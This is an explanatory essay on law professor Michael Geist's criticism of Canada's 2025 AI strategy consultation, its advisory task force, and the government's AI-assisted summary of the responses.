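# Michael Geist on Canada's 2025 AI strategy consultation and task force

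## Geist, the AI minister and the consultation of October 2025

In October 2025 the Canadian federal government gave the public a month to comment on a new national strategy for artificial intelligence. It also appointed outside advisers to an AI Strategy Task Force, which was to collect ideas from its members' own contacts and report alongside the public consultation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, ran the exercise, which the government called a "sprint". The strategy came out in June 2026. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised ISED's summary of the responses and then the strategy. He had formed firm views on how Ottawa should consult people about AI well before the consultation, while watching an earlier AI bill fail.

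### Geist and the failed AI bill

Geist holds the Canada Research Chair in Internet and E-commerce Law. He writes a blog on digital policy, hosts the podcast Law Bytes and has been a regular columnist for the Globe and Mail and the Toronto Star. *About*, the biography on his website, also lists several edited books on copyright and seats on the board of Internet Archive Canada and the advisory board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. These affiliations are relevant to his views on copyright and AI training.

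He is also a familiar witness in Parliament. In October 2023 he told MPs that he had first appeared before a House of Commons committee in March 1999, on the bill that became Canada's private-sector privacy law, according to the transcript in openparliament.ca's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2023). He testified on AI again in the last days of the sprint. According to his blog (Geist, 2025), he complained that debates about new technology too often treat it "as a threat" and asked for a risk analysis that covers the policy response as well as the technology. So he does not approach the consultation as an advocate of heavy AI regulation who resents the government for not providing it.

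The earlier bill was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Justin Trudeau's government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a consumer privacy law and a law creating a tribunal for privacy cases. According to *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), AIDA would have required developers and operators of "high-impact" AI systems to assess risks, keep records and disclose key information, with fines and criminal charges for violations. ISED drafted it without public consultation. The department then held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, only nine of them with civil society, according to *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025). A Commons committee heard 137 witnesses, and the government offered amendments in November 2023. According to the law firm Gowling WLG,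 the committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when it died on 6 January 2025 with the prorogation of Parliament (the formal end of a session).

AIDA died when Parliament was prorogued, as every unfinished government bill does, so the lack of consultation was not the only cause. Brandusescu and Sieber argue that the drafters' omissions, including the failure to consult, drew so many objections that the bill ran out of time. Attard-Frost also blames vague drafting and a collapsing government.

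Geist wanted AIDA withdrawn long before that. In the spring of 2023, some of Canada's leading AI experts signed a public letter, coordinated from the Montreal research institute Mila, urging MPs to move AIDA forward before the summer because AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Geist (2023) replied in *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on its AI Bill* that the bill left almost everything of substance to later regulations, which would take years to write, and that it "never received a full public consultation". He counted at most 43 sitting days before the summer break, too few for hearings, a clause-by-clause review, a Commons vote and a second review in the Senate. He also disliked the bundling of privacy and AI in Bill C-27, because committee witnesses typically get five minutes for an opening statement and someone expert in both subjects would have to choose which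 to address.

Geist wanted to scrap AIDA, put privacy reform first and start over on AI with "a real consultation". It should cover what regulation ought to prioritise, which principles should underlie it, who should administer and oversee it, and how the law could keep up with the technology. By October 2023 he was putting this more mildly, describing his testimony on Bill C-27 in *Inside the Hearings on Privacy and AI Reform* (Geist, 2023) as a case for fixing the process and reforming the bill.

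### The new minister

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as prime minister in 2025, created the post of AI minister that May and gave it to Evan Solomon. Within days Geist published an op-ed in the Globe and Mail and reposted it on his blog. The post looked to him "like an impossible job dressed up in ambition". In *Solomon’s Choice*, Geist (2025) wrote that the Trudeau government had combined billions in spending promises with ill-considered legislation, and he doubted that more of either would solve the new minister's problem.

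Geist argued that any Canadian spending on AI would be a rounding error compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies and governments worldwide were investing. He acknowledged that public money could help a domestic industry get started, but cited recent federal bets on electric vehicle manufacturing and e-commerce as a warning.

Geist wrote that Canada would have to choose between the European and American approaches to regulating AI, though he did not say which he would pick. AIDA had largely followed the European Union's AI Act, but he thought Europe's rush to regulate had started to look damaging to countries that still hoped to lead in the technology. Canada might lose companies and capital to the United States if it copied Europe. The American approach under President Trump favoured growth and flexible guidelines, but adopting it might leave Canada facing real harms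 with no effective legal response.

Geist also worried about who would be in charge. AI policy involved the industry department, Canadian Heritage (which has an important role in copyright), Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board. He expected the file to drift into "shared responsibility", which in his experience means long delays while officials protect their turf. In the op-ed, he advised Solomon to begin by asking the right questions, but did not mention consulting the public.

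Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, at an Ottawa event organised by the think tank Canada 2020. *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (Global News, 2025) reported him as saying that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Geist (2025) later paraphrased this, fairly, as a warning that government may have "over-indexed" on AI regulation. Solomon still saw a role for regulation. He compared AI innovation to a bucking bronco, and said the point of regulation was to stop the horse kicking people in the face, not to saddle it. He said that his regulatory focus would be data protection and privacy, and that Bill C-27 was "not gone" but needed another look.

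BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* quotes Solomon as saying in the same June speech that the government would not "go into a little black box, do a consultation with 5,000 people" and emerge with a purely Canadian regulatory solution, because that would be a waste of time. Less than four months later he opened a consultation that drew more than twice that number. On a generous reading, the two don't flatly contradict each other, because in June he was objecting to a country writing AI rules alone. In the speech he also named four priorities for his ministry: scaling up the Canadian industry, driving adoption, earning public trust and securing sovereignty over the technology. ISED organised the October consultation around nearly the same four.

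### How ISED built the sprint

Canada adopted the first national AI strategy of any country in 2017, committing $125 million, and updated it in 2022. On 24 September 2025, at the All In conference in Montreal, Solomon announced that he would replace it early. A task force of about 20 people from industry, academia and civil society would consult their networks and report to him in November, Global News reported in *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says* (2025). On 26 September he named the members and launched the task force, along with a consultation that ran from 1 to 31 October. The government called the consultation a "30-day national sprint", according to *Help define the next chapter of Canada's AI leadership* (2025), a University of British Columbia notice to its researchers.

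Members of the public could answer an online survey or email a submission in any form, according to *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* by Teresa Scassa, a colleague of Geist's at Ottawa who followed the process closely. Solomon described this track on LinkedIn as "open to everyone", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*.

ISED assigned each adviser to one of eight themes and told them to consult their networks on it. Scassa counted 26 advisers at the launch, and the final list in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* has 28. Critics objected almost immediately to the deadline and the membership.

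Both tracks used the same themes and the same 26 questions, which ISED printed in an annex to its summary of the results, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026).

| Theme | Survey questions | Task force members | One thing ISED asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 4 | How Canada can keep its research edge |
| Adoption by industry and governments | 3 | 3 | What stands in the way of adoption |
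| Commercialization | 3 | 3 | How to grow companies and keep ownership in Canada |
| Scaling companies and attracting investment | 4 | 4 | What support would produce stronger Canadian firms |
| Safe AI and public trust | 3 | 4 | Which standards and regulations AI products need |
| Education and skills | 3 | 4 | How to spread AI literacy fairly |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 3 | How much sovereign computing capacity Canada needs |
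| Security | 3 | 3 | How to protect critical infrastructure, data and models |

Only one of the 26 questions mentions regulation. In 2023, Geist had asked for a consultation on what AI regulation should prioritise and how to administer it. The 2025 consultation was about industrial strategy, with a section on trust. That is not necessarily a flaw, since ISED was preparing a strategy rather than a bill, but it means the sprint could not make up for the lack of consultation on AIDA.

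More than 11,300 people and organisations took part in the online consultation, which ISED called the largest public consultation in the department's history. They gave over 64,600 answers, so the average respondent answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. ISED also received close to 300 policy papers, letters and other submissions that did not follow the questionnaire, from businesses, academics, government bodies, non-governmental organisations and private individuals. The 28 task force members filed 32 reports, because some wrote more than one.

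About 83% of online respondents said they were answering as individuals and 17% for an organisation. Just over half described themselves as interested Canadians, 19% as business representatives and 13% as academics or researchers. Fewer respondents gave other details. Only 1,860, roughly one in six, named a sector, and 35% of those were from information technology and cybersecurity, according to ISED's web page on the consultation, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*. Only 3,146 gave an age group.

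People could also comment anonymously. When Solomon appeared before the Commons science committee that December, its vice-chair, Bloc Québécois MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, worried that this might let foreign actors influence the strategy, Global News reported in *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). Solomon answered that the government would release all the information on the consultation, including a list of commenters, with the strategy.

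### From the sprint to the strategy

- 24 September 2025: Solomon promises the new strategy before the end of the year. It had been due at the end of 2026, he said, and Canada "can't afford to wait", according to BetaKit's *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule* (2025).
- 1 to 31 October 2025: The sprint takes place.
- 3 December 2025: Solomon tells the Commons science committee that the strategy will come "in the new year". He does not explain the delay. BetaKit, in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, later put it down to the need to absorb more than 11,000 submissions.
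- 23 January 2026: The strategy is now Ottawa's focus for the first quarter, Osman reports in *Updated AI strategy to be Ottawa’s focus in Q1, Solomon says* (2026).
- 2 February 2026: ISED publishes its summary of the responses, on the date that Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) records. Geist publishes a critique of it two days later.
- 31 March 2026: Solomon says the strategy is "ready to go" but that other issues and parliamentary business have held it up. He is still open to adding measures, Hemmadi reports in *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events* (2026).
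- Late May 2026: Carney says that the strategy will be out the following week. Solomon had told Global News a month earlier that the government was holding more consultations.
- 4 June 2026: Carney launches the strategy under the title "AI for All", seven months after the public's deadline. Geist, in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), responds the same day that it puts off many of the hard policy choices.

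## Deciding how long to consult and whom to ask

Solomon gave the public and the AI Strategy Task Force the same 30 days and named the task force's members himself. Geist shared some of the critics' doubts about these choices but said much less about them than others did. He later came to think well of the task force's work.

### The 30-day limit

Solomon defended the deadline on the day he announced the task force. He told an audience in Toronto that government too often suffers from "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis", and that a tight timeline would avoid producing policy that was already out of date, according to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force*.

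Some outsiders agreed. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told The Canadian Press that 30 days was "almost unheard of" for updating a national AI strategy, but he liked the urgency because the technology was moving fast and Canada wasn't keeping up. The story, carried by radio station CKOM, cited a C.D. Howe Institute paper that ranked Canada second globally for top-tier AI researchers but 20th among OECD countries for AI adoption in 2023. If slow adoption is Canada's main problem, delaying the strategy does real harm.

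Scassa argued that the deadline would skew who took part, because short deadlines favour people with time and resources and are hardest on civil society groups, small businesses and individuals who are already busy at work or at home. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), the country's largest union, made a similar complaint even though one of its researchers sat on the task force. In a letter to Solomon that November, CUPE (2025) said many groups needed more time to read the materials, consult their own networks and write a thoughtful response.

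Some of the advisers were uneasy too. Drawing on a government briefing, Patriquin (2025) reported in *Carney's haste may make bad AI policy* that each had 30 days to consult a network and write a memo of five to seven pages. "I'm not happy about it," said Ian Rae, a task force member who had founded one of the first Canadian-owned cloud platforms. Others expected such a mixed group to produce contradictory recommendations, and one member worried that the government had already made its plan and the task force was just for show. Patriquin was less suspicious. The government had appointed another member who had called a federally funded deal for the Toronto AI company Cohere to buy computing capacity from an American firm "a dumb, dumb deal", and he took this as a sign that it could tolerate criticism.

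The deadline did not obviously reduce turnout, though Scassa wondered how many more people would have taken part if they had had more time. It probably did more harm to submissions from organisations, which often have to consult their members and agree on a position before they can write.

The argument from urgency looks weaker in hindsight. Civil society groups asked for an extension to 2 February 2026, which turned out to be the day ISED published its summary of the responses, four months before the strategy came out. Solomon could not have known this in September, when he planned to publish the strategy by the end of the year. But by early December he knew it would be late, and ISED still gave the public no extension. The government did hold further consultations in the spring. According to CUPE's *Liberal AI strategy puts Big Tech ahead of workers*, the Liberals were claiming by the time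 the strategy came out that they had slowed down the rushed process and listened to people's concerns, but CUPE was unconvinced.

### Who sat on the task force

Ottawa already had a standing Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, created in 2019. The government's launch announcement, reprinted in Motion and Mechatronics' *Government of Canada Launches AI Strategy Task Force and Public Engagement* (2025), distinguished the new task force by its "mission-focused, time-limited mandate". Members were to give recommendations in their own areas of expertise. They didn't have to negotiate a joint report, which saved time and let them disagree. Hemmadi's *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders* (2025) reports little overlap between the old bodies and the new one, although both co-chairs of the Advisory Council joined the task force.

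The table sorts the 28 people in ISED's *AI Strategy Taskforce* by the main position listed for each. It counts an independent technology adviser with the companies and a student with the universities.

| Theme | Companies | Universities | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Adoption | 2 | 0 | 1 (Build Canada) |
| Commercialization | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling and investment | 1 | 1 | 2 (Creative Destruction Lab, Council of Canadian Innovators) |
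| Safe AI and public trust | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Education and skills | 1 | 1 | 2 (First Nations Technology Council, CUPE) |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 0 | 1 (Digital Moment) |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 2 (Centre for International Governance Innovation, LawZero) |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 8 |

Companies supplied 12 of the 28 task force members, or 43%. Three more came from organisations close to business: the Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for technology companies; the Creative Destruction Lab, which runs a programme for start-ups; and Build Canada, which technology entrepreneurs set up to promote economic growth. Including them brings the business side to 15, just over half. The task force leaned towards industry, as Scassa and others said, but on numbers alone it is a bit strong to call it "industry-dominated", as some social-sector leaders did in Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs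 a Civil Society and Communities council*.

The task force has no civil liberties or privacy organisation, no environmental group and nobody from the arts. A coalition of cultural organisations told MPs on the Heritage committee in early October that it was disappointed to be left out. Even Blit, who liked the pace, thought the membership seemed weighted towards industry, and asked who would argue for AI literacy and for benefits that reached every Canadian. Solomon had already said he didn't expect praise for his list because "it ain't going to be perfect". His spokesperson responded to the criticism by saying that the group was diverse by region and sector.

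In *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, written at the launch, Scassa praised the members as talented and public-spirited but noted that only three of the 26 were working on safety and public trust. Few members specialised in ethics or social science, and none in labour or the environment. She concluded that the government already had a strategy in mind and wanted recommendations to support it.

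She also objected to the instruction that members consult their own networks, which "sounds a lot like insider networking". Advisers' contacts tend to resemble them, so gaps in the membership would carry over into the advice. She doubted that private citizens' conversations with their contacts would leave records that anyone could request under the Access to Information Act. The public could later read the advisers' recommendations but had no way to find out whom they had talked to.

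One task force member's business ties became a political issue a year later. Patrick Pichette, a venture capitalist and former chief financial officer of Google, advised on scaling companies and attracting investment. He later became the government's digital transformation chief and left Cohere's board when he took the job. *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that MPs questioned him about the company in November 2026. He had once urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion, and he promised to stay out of government business involving it. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, had also been on the task force, in the group on safe AI and public trust. This doesn't prove that either gave self-interested advice, but a panel recruited from a small national industry will include people who stand to gain from the policies they recommend, which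 is one reason to want enough members who don't.

### Why the count varies between 26, 27 and 28

Solomon's task force started with 26 members. By 7 October 2025, The Canadian Press counted 27 and mentioned a representative of a public sector union, evidently CUPE's Sarah Ryan, who was not on the first list. Her addition partly addressed Scassa's complaint about labour.

The 28th member joined after a protest by Black scholars. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary who studies racial bias in AI, noticed that none of the 27 members was Black and asked Solomon's office about it. The office said it could not confirm that any member identified as Black. Christian then posted a composite of the members' portraits on LinkedIn and helped draft an open letter to Carney and Solomon, which 60 people signed and sent on 15 October, he wrote in Policy Options (2025). He objected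 on grounds of expertise as well as fairness. Facial recognition systems frequently misidentify Black people, for example, and he wanted members who had studied such failures.

The government added Doyin Adeyemi, a Black student in a joint law and business programme at the University of Toronto, on the day the scholars sent their letter, according to CBA National's *'A clear act of tokenism'*. Given the timing, the addition may have been a response to the earlier criticism rather than to the letter. ISED assigned Adeyemi to safe AI and public trust, which brought that group to four members from the three Scassa had counted. Christian did not object to including a student, but he thought the government had passed over many qualified Black experts to make a symbolic appointment. He refused to make a submission.

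### The boycott and the People's Consultation

A larger group also refused. In *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy* (2025), 41 organisations and 123 individuals asked the government to extend the deadline, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, which they said used leading language and put business interests first. The signatories included Amnesty International's two Canadian sections, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association and several of Geist's colleagues in the Ottawa law faculty, but not Geist or Scassa.

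Most of the letter lists harms, from deepfake pornography and biased hiring software to data centres' use of water and power. The signatories argued that people needed more than 30 days to weigh these against the benefits, and that the communities most affected had the least representation on the task force. They called the exercise a "pseudo-consultation" and declined to take part. The letter is dated 6 November, after the consultation had closed, although the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025) shows that it was circulating by 1 November. Either way, ISED had little chance to extend the deadline before it passed.

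Fung explains in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the digital rights group OpenMedia joined the refusal by signing the letter, but still sent the ministers and the task force its own recommendations on 5 November, drawing on a survey of its supporters with 3,020 responses. OpenMedia wanted its members' concerns on the record and asked for a new, broader consultation.

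The organisers of the letter opened an alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, on 21 January 2026. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) reported that people could send basic comments or expert analyses, or hold small community gatherings. According to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, participants could also address whether Canadians should adopt AI at all, a question ISED had largely treated as settled in its survey. Submissions stayed open until 15 March, nearly eight weeks.

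The People's Consultation attracted 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. ISED's survey drew far more responses, mostly from individuals answering a few questions, so the nearly 300 papers and letters that ISED received separately are a fairer comparison. Even by that comparison, the extra time did not bring in many submissions, perhaps because people doubted that the government would act on a process it hadn't asked for.

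### What Geist said about the process

Geist thinks governments can consult too much. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Geist (2017) complained of a "consultation crisis" under Trudeau, whose government was consulting on so many digital policy questions at once that only well-funded organisations could keep up. Public interest groups were running out of money, and a consultation on the national intellectual property strategy had drawn just 18 responses, including his own. He also worried about "consultation theatre", in which officials ask for comments to validate a decision or without intending to act on them.

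Geist wanted the government to fund civil society groups, disclose who had taken part and what they had submitted, and show that the public's input affected policy. He did not want it to consult less, and he did not ask for a longer deadline. But a 30-day limit is hardest on the underfunded groups he worried about in 2017, so Scassa's objection fits well with his.

Geist was restrained in his criticism during the sprint. On 30 October 2025, the day before it closed, he wrote that the consultation "has attracted criticism for its short time frame". He added that the Heritage committee's study of AI and the creative sector, though perhaps narrower, had featured a broader range of perspectives. The first remark reports other people's criticism, and the second criticizes the sprint only indirectly. He doesn't seem to have published a fuller objection of his own that September or October. His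 blog has no posts tagged "consultation" between October 2017 and February 2026. He also sent the consultation what he called "a brief submission" rather than joining the boycott.

Geist warned against haste when he testified before the Commons industry committee in March 2026. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (2026) called the pressure to act quickly on AI regulation "understandable but risky" and described Bill C-27 as a rushed response to it. Michael Guglielmin, a Conservative MP, then asked him to elaborate on calling the government's AI consultation "consultation theatre". Geist replied that his concern was with the official summaries of the responses, and he credited the government with publishing the advisers' reports and the raw data (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026).

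By then he had already softened his view of the task force. In February 2026, Geist recalled in *An Illusion of Consensus* that he had been sceptical of it, "fearing that it was missing too many voices and was given too little time". Later that month he discussed the consultation with Jaxson Khan, a former senior policy adviser to the industry minister, on his podcast (*The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 258*). In his introduction, he again mentioned criticism of the consultation's speed and of the perspectives missing from the task force.

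The advisers' 32 reports changed his mind. He used ChatGPT and Perplexity AI to summarize their main themes and disagreements, and concluded that the advisers had taken their mandate seriously and had given "candid, action-oriented advice", some of it uncomfortable for the government. He still thought the group would have benefited from some additional perspectives, but he did not repeat his worry that it had too little time.

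## Reporting what was said: the government summary against the advisers' reports

Geist came to prefer the advisers' reports to the government's summary of them. ISED published both on 2 February 2026. It had used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to sort submissions and draft parts of the summary. Critics therefore questioned ISED's candour and its use of AI.

### How ISED used AI to write the summary

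ISED ran more than 64,600 answers to open-ended questions through SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built a "classification pipeline" that used four language models to clean up the answers and sort them into a fixed list of themes and subthemes. The models were Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash.

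Staff checked the work at several stages and, according to ISED, made sure that the pipeline categorized answers correctly at least 90% of the time. ISED also consulted outside Canadian researchers, who suggested using the advisers' reports to help find important minority opinions. The department then drew on the pipeline's output to write the summary, paraphrasing some passages and copying others directly. ISED discloses all this on a page near the end, where the sentence about copying appears twice in almost the same words.

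With a 90% success rate, as many as 6,460 of the 64,600 answers could be in the wrong category. That would hardly affect a broad theme, but it could hide an opinion that only a few hundred people held. The rate also covers only the sorting. A model can sort an answer correctly and still understate its point when condensing thousands of answers into a paragraph. ISED reports no success rate for that step, though it says human reviewers "validated and refined" the results.

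ISED used the same approach on the advisers' 32 reports, though it had much less reason to. The reports totalled 348 pages, and a human reporter read all of them within the week for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*.

On 5 February, before the House of Commons ethics committee, Solomon defended the use of AI, saying it had done in eight days what might otherwise have taken eight months. Bloc Québécois MP Luc Thériault read him a remark by Jonathan Roberge, a professor at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, who had compared asking AI for a report on AI to a dog chewing its own tail. Solomon answered that the AI summaries "were not determinative" and that he and his team had read the task force reports themselves.

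In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost raised more specific objections. ISED had not published its prompts, its criteria for sorting answers or its procedures for checking them, and had not explained why it needed four models. Three of the four came from American companies, although ISED called the exercise "Canadian-centred AI adoption". Respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers. ISED removed names from the public dataset, but descriptions of people's jobs and personal anecdotes could still identify them.

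Attard-Frost also complained that readers could not tell how common each opinion was. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for talent and that "many" warned of an AI bubble, but gave no figures for either. The omission is hard to excuse, since a system that assigns every answer to a theme should make counting easy. Without numbers, ISED could list calls for robust regulation beside calls for fast adoption and leave readers to guess which had more support. Attard-Frost called the result a "false consensus", close to the phrase Geist had used a week earlier.

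### Geist's comparison

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, published on 4 February, Geist reasoned that if the government could use AI to summarize the advisers' reports, he could too. He compared ISED's summary with ChatGPT and Perplexity summaries of the reports' themes and disagreements, and concluded that ISED had consistently softened direct advice into "government-speak".

Geist wrote that the advisers saw execution as Canada's weakness, because the country does excellent research but fails to commercialize it, adopt it or build large companies on it. ISED presented its policy areas as parallel priorities, which Geist took to mean that "everything matters", with few trade-offs shown. BetaKit's reporter also found the advisers' diagnosis in the reports and called it "remarkably consistent". Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*, found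 that many advisers lamented Canada's poor record of turning research into products.

ISED reported that nearly all the advisers wanted to bridge the gap between research and the market, but it left out their blunt judgement of Canada's performance so far. But Geist slightly overstated the advisers' agreement when he wrote that they consistently placed the problem outside research and talent. Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta wanted to expand a research chairs programme that he called an "AI talent factory". Gail Murphy of the University of British Columbia asked for more support for fundamental research and one or two new research hubs.

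According to Geist, the advisers thought that countries that move fast will lead in AI, while those that hesitate will be left regulating what others have built. Some blamed the government for slow procurement, funding decisions and approvals. Adam Keating, who runs the software company CoLab, wrote that velocity would be "the most critical factor" in the race. ISED mentioned several remedies, such as fast-track visas and simpler funding applications, but it did not say that delay might already have harmed Canada, so Geist's criticism is fair.

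Geist could have doubts about a rushed consultation and still complain that the government had played down its advisers' calls for speed. He was objecting that ISED had left out their view, which he could do without sharing it. The advisers also mostly wanted Ottawa to buy, fund and approve things faster, and it could do that without limiting public comment to 30 days. Some tension remains, because a longer consultation can delay the strategy, and an adviser who thinks Canada is losing a race might accept a rough consultation to get an early start. In practice, the rush mainly affected respondents. ISED gave them one month to comment and took another three to publish its summary.

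**Access to capital.** Some advisers had specific and contentious ideas about funding. Michael Serbinis, the chief executive of League, proposed $9 billion in new public financing programmes, including a $5 billion sovereign wealth fund. Pichette wanted Ottawa to make Canada's eight largest pension funds invest in a new technology venture fund, and eventually put 5% of their capital into national technology priorities and new industries. Whether to direct people's retirement savings into domestic technology is plainly a political choice. In its section on the advisers, ISED wrote of "refined tax and venture capital frameworks" and did not mention pension funds. This supports Geist's complaint that ISED referred to the shortage of capital without discussing the politics.

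Geist wrote that some advisers thought grants protected companies from market discipline and that the government should buy from them instead. Sonia Sennik of the Creative Destruction Lab wanted "procurement over grants". James Neufeld, who runs Samdesk, complained that grants and innovation programmes often tie up talent in "zombie" companies with no commercial traction.

Geist went too far in saying that the summary "simply doesn't engage with the issue". ISED reported that advisers wanted the government to act as an "early adopter or anchor customer", and it found "broad consensus" on modernizing procurement. But it omitted the criticism of grants, and it listed grants among the advisers' recommendations in the same paragraph as procurement. A reader would conclude that the advisers wanted both, when some of them wanted procurement instead of grants.

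Geist also mentioned disagreements over digital sovereignty without giving examples, but the reports contain some. Benjamin Bergen, then head of the Council of Canadian Innovators, wanted cloud services that were "as-Canadian-as-possible". Garth Gibson of the data storage company Vdura suggested that international cloud providers could help operate national computing facilities, and Keating wanted incentives for every major foreign AI company to set up in Canada. ISED stressed reducing reliance on foreign-controlled infrastructure.

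### A worked example: regulation

Geist thought the most important gap was on trust and safety. Nearly all the advisers agreed that Canadians would have to trust AI before they adopted it, but disagreed about whether new regulation would help.

In its section on the advisers, ISED reported "widespread support for integrating ethical safeguards and streamlined regulatory frameworks", including tiered risk assessments and clear privacy standards. In its conclusion, it found "general consensus among participants" that public trust requires openness, accountability and strong governance, backed by certification, outside audits and public education about AI.

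Taylor Owen, who runs a research centre on technology and democracy at McGill University, asked for much more than that in his *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (Owen, 2026). He wanted Canada to move beyond voluntary ethics frameworks and industry self-regulation to binding law. He proposed a Digital Safety Commission to oversee social media and consumer AI, with the power to demand data from companies, audit their algorithms and impose penalties. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risks of their systems before and after release, with stronger protections for children. He thought the government could do most of this by amending and reintroducing its earlier bills on online harms and consumer privacy.

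Daniel Debow, the chair of Build Canada, wanted the government to "avoid new regulations" and not to revive AIDA. Hemmadi (2025), in *Build Canada's Debow calls for no new regulations, capital gains breaks*, reported this from a memo reflecting his task force submission. In the submission itself, Debow argued that new rules could "stifle AI adoption" and that Ottawa should apply existing privacy, security and other laws. If Ottawa had to regulate, he said, the rules should be "clear and lightweight" and ready within six months.

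Owen did not want AIDA back either, at least for now, because he thought Canada could start with narrower laws and decide later whether it needed a general one. But the two men disagreed about whether AI companies should have new legal duties and a regulator able to punish them. Both could probably have accepted ISED's phrase "streamlined regulatory frameworks", so someone who read only the summary would not learn that one adviser wanted a powerful new regulator while another wanted no new regulation.

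A week after Geist's post, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI task force is split* that other advisers took positions in between or went further. Pineau, of Cohere, also preferred to rely on existing laws but wanted a new federal unit to help departments write rules for their own sectors. Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency, wanted AI developers to report critical incidents and near misses. Adeyemi called for bans on uses such as real-time biometric surveillance.

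Bergen thought it was too late for Canadian rules to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate applications that might emerge later. The industry advisers generally wanted lighter rules than the academics did, but there were exceptions. Cari Covent, a former Canadian Tire executive, wanted a national system to track and investigate AI failures, from self-driving car accidents to major errors by automated services.

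### Weaknesses in Geist's test

A chatbot asked for disagreements will usually find some, whereas ISED had set its models to look for common themes. The two summaries would probably have differed in tone even if neither side had an agenda. Geist also used language models to check the work of other language models, and both may make similar mistakes. He published the ChatGPT summary but not the Perplexity one, so readers cannot compare them. His post does not name any advisers or quote their reports.

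People who read the advisers' reports also found disagreements, so the chatbots are unlikely to have invented them. BetaKit's reporter found that the advisers' ideas "varied widely" and sometimes conflicted. Jaxson Khan, a former ministerial adviser who later discussed the consultation on Geist's podcast, read through some of the reports and wrote that the diagnosis was often consistent "but the prescriptions are not", according to BetaKit. He saw real conflicts between backing a few winning companies and building a broad industry, and between moving fast and taking time to earn trust. Hemmadi's account of the split on regulation also supports Geist's main point, and none of these three readings depended on Geist's prompts.

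ISED warned in its conclusion that it was "not relaying a granular view" of the consultation. That is a reasonable defence of a short summary of 64,600 survey answers, but a weaker one for a summary of what 28 chosen experts said, because a minister who asks for expert advice needs to know where the experts disagree.

### What the public wanted

Geist's February post was almost entirely about the advisers. He wrote that the government had posted their reports but not the public's responses, though he seems to have been mistaken about the responses. ISED (2026) lists its dataset of public responses as published on 2 February, two days before his post, and the summary gave its location. By March, Geist was crediting the government with releasing the data.

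Scassa focused on ISED's account of the public responses and made nearly the opposite complaint about regulation. She found that respondents wanted "meaningful regulation", penalties and strict liability laws (which make companies pay for harm even if they were not careless). She wrote that ISED's conclusion reduced this to "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks. She considered certification, audits and literacy programmes little more than self-regulation unless backed by law, and called the result "a rather convenient consensus" around what the government probably meant to do anyway. She missed that ISED's conclusion does mention strict liability laws, under security, but her general point about the change in tone still holds.

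Geist thought ISED had exaggerated the advisers' agreement on regulation, while Scassa thought it had understated the public's demand for it. Both can be right, because ISED's conclusion grouped thousands of members of the public with 28 advisers and reported a consensus among "participants". This hides the advisers' disagreements and makes the public's demand seem weaker than it was. Scassa also pointed out that people slant summaries even without AI, and that Geist could check this one only because ISED had published the material behind it. She wanted publishing such material to become standard government practice.

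In April 2026, BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* supplied some of the missing figures. BetaKit's journalists used text analysis software to find common terms in the public responses, edited them into keyword lists for four themes, and wrote a short program to count the keywords. Words about economic growth appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about ethical harms in 34.6%, although the article gives the second figure as 32% elsewhere. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%.

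The keyword search behind these numbers cannot distinguish a person who fears for their privacy from one who thinks the worry is overblown. Respondents may also have echoed phrases from ISED's own questions, such as "ethically grounded" and "investment attraction". And because respondents chose to take part, the numbers don't measure what Canadians in general think, though BetaKit sometimes implies that they do.

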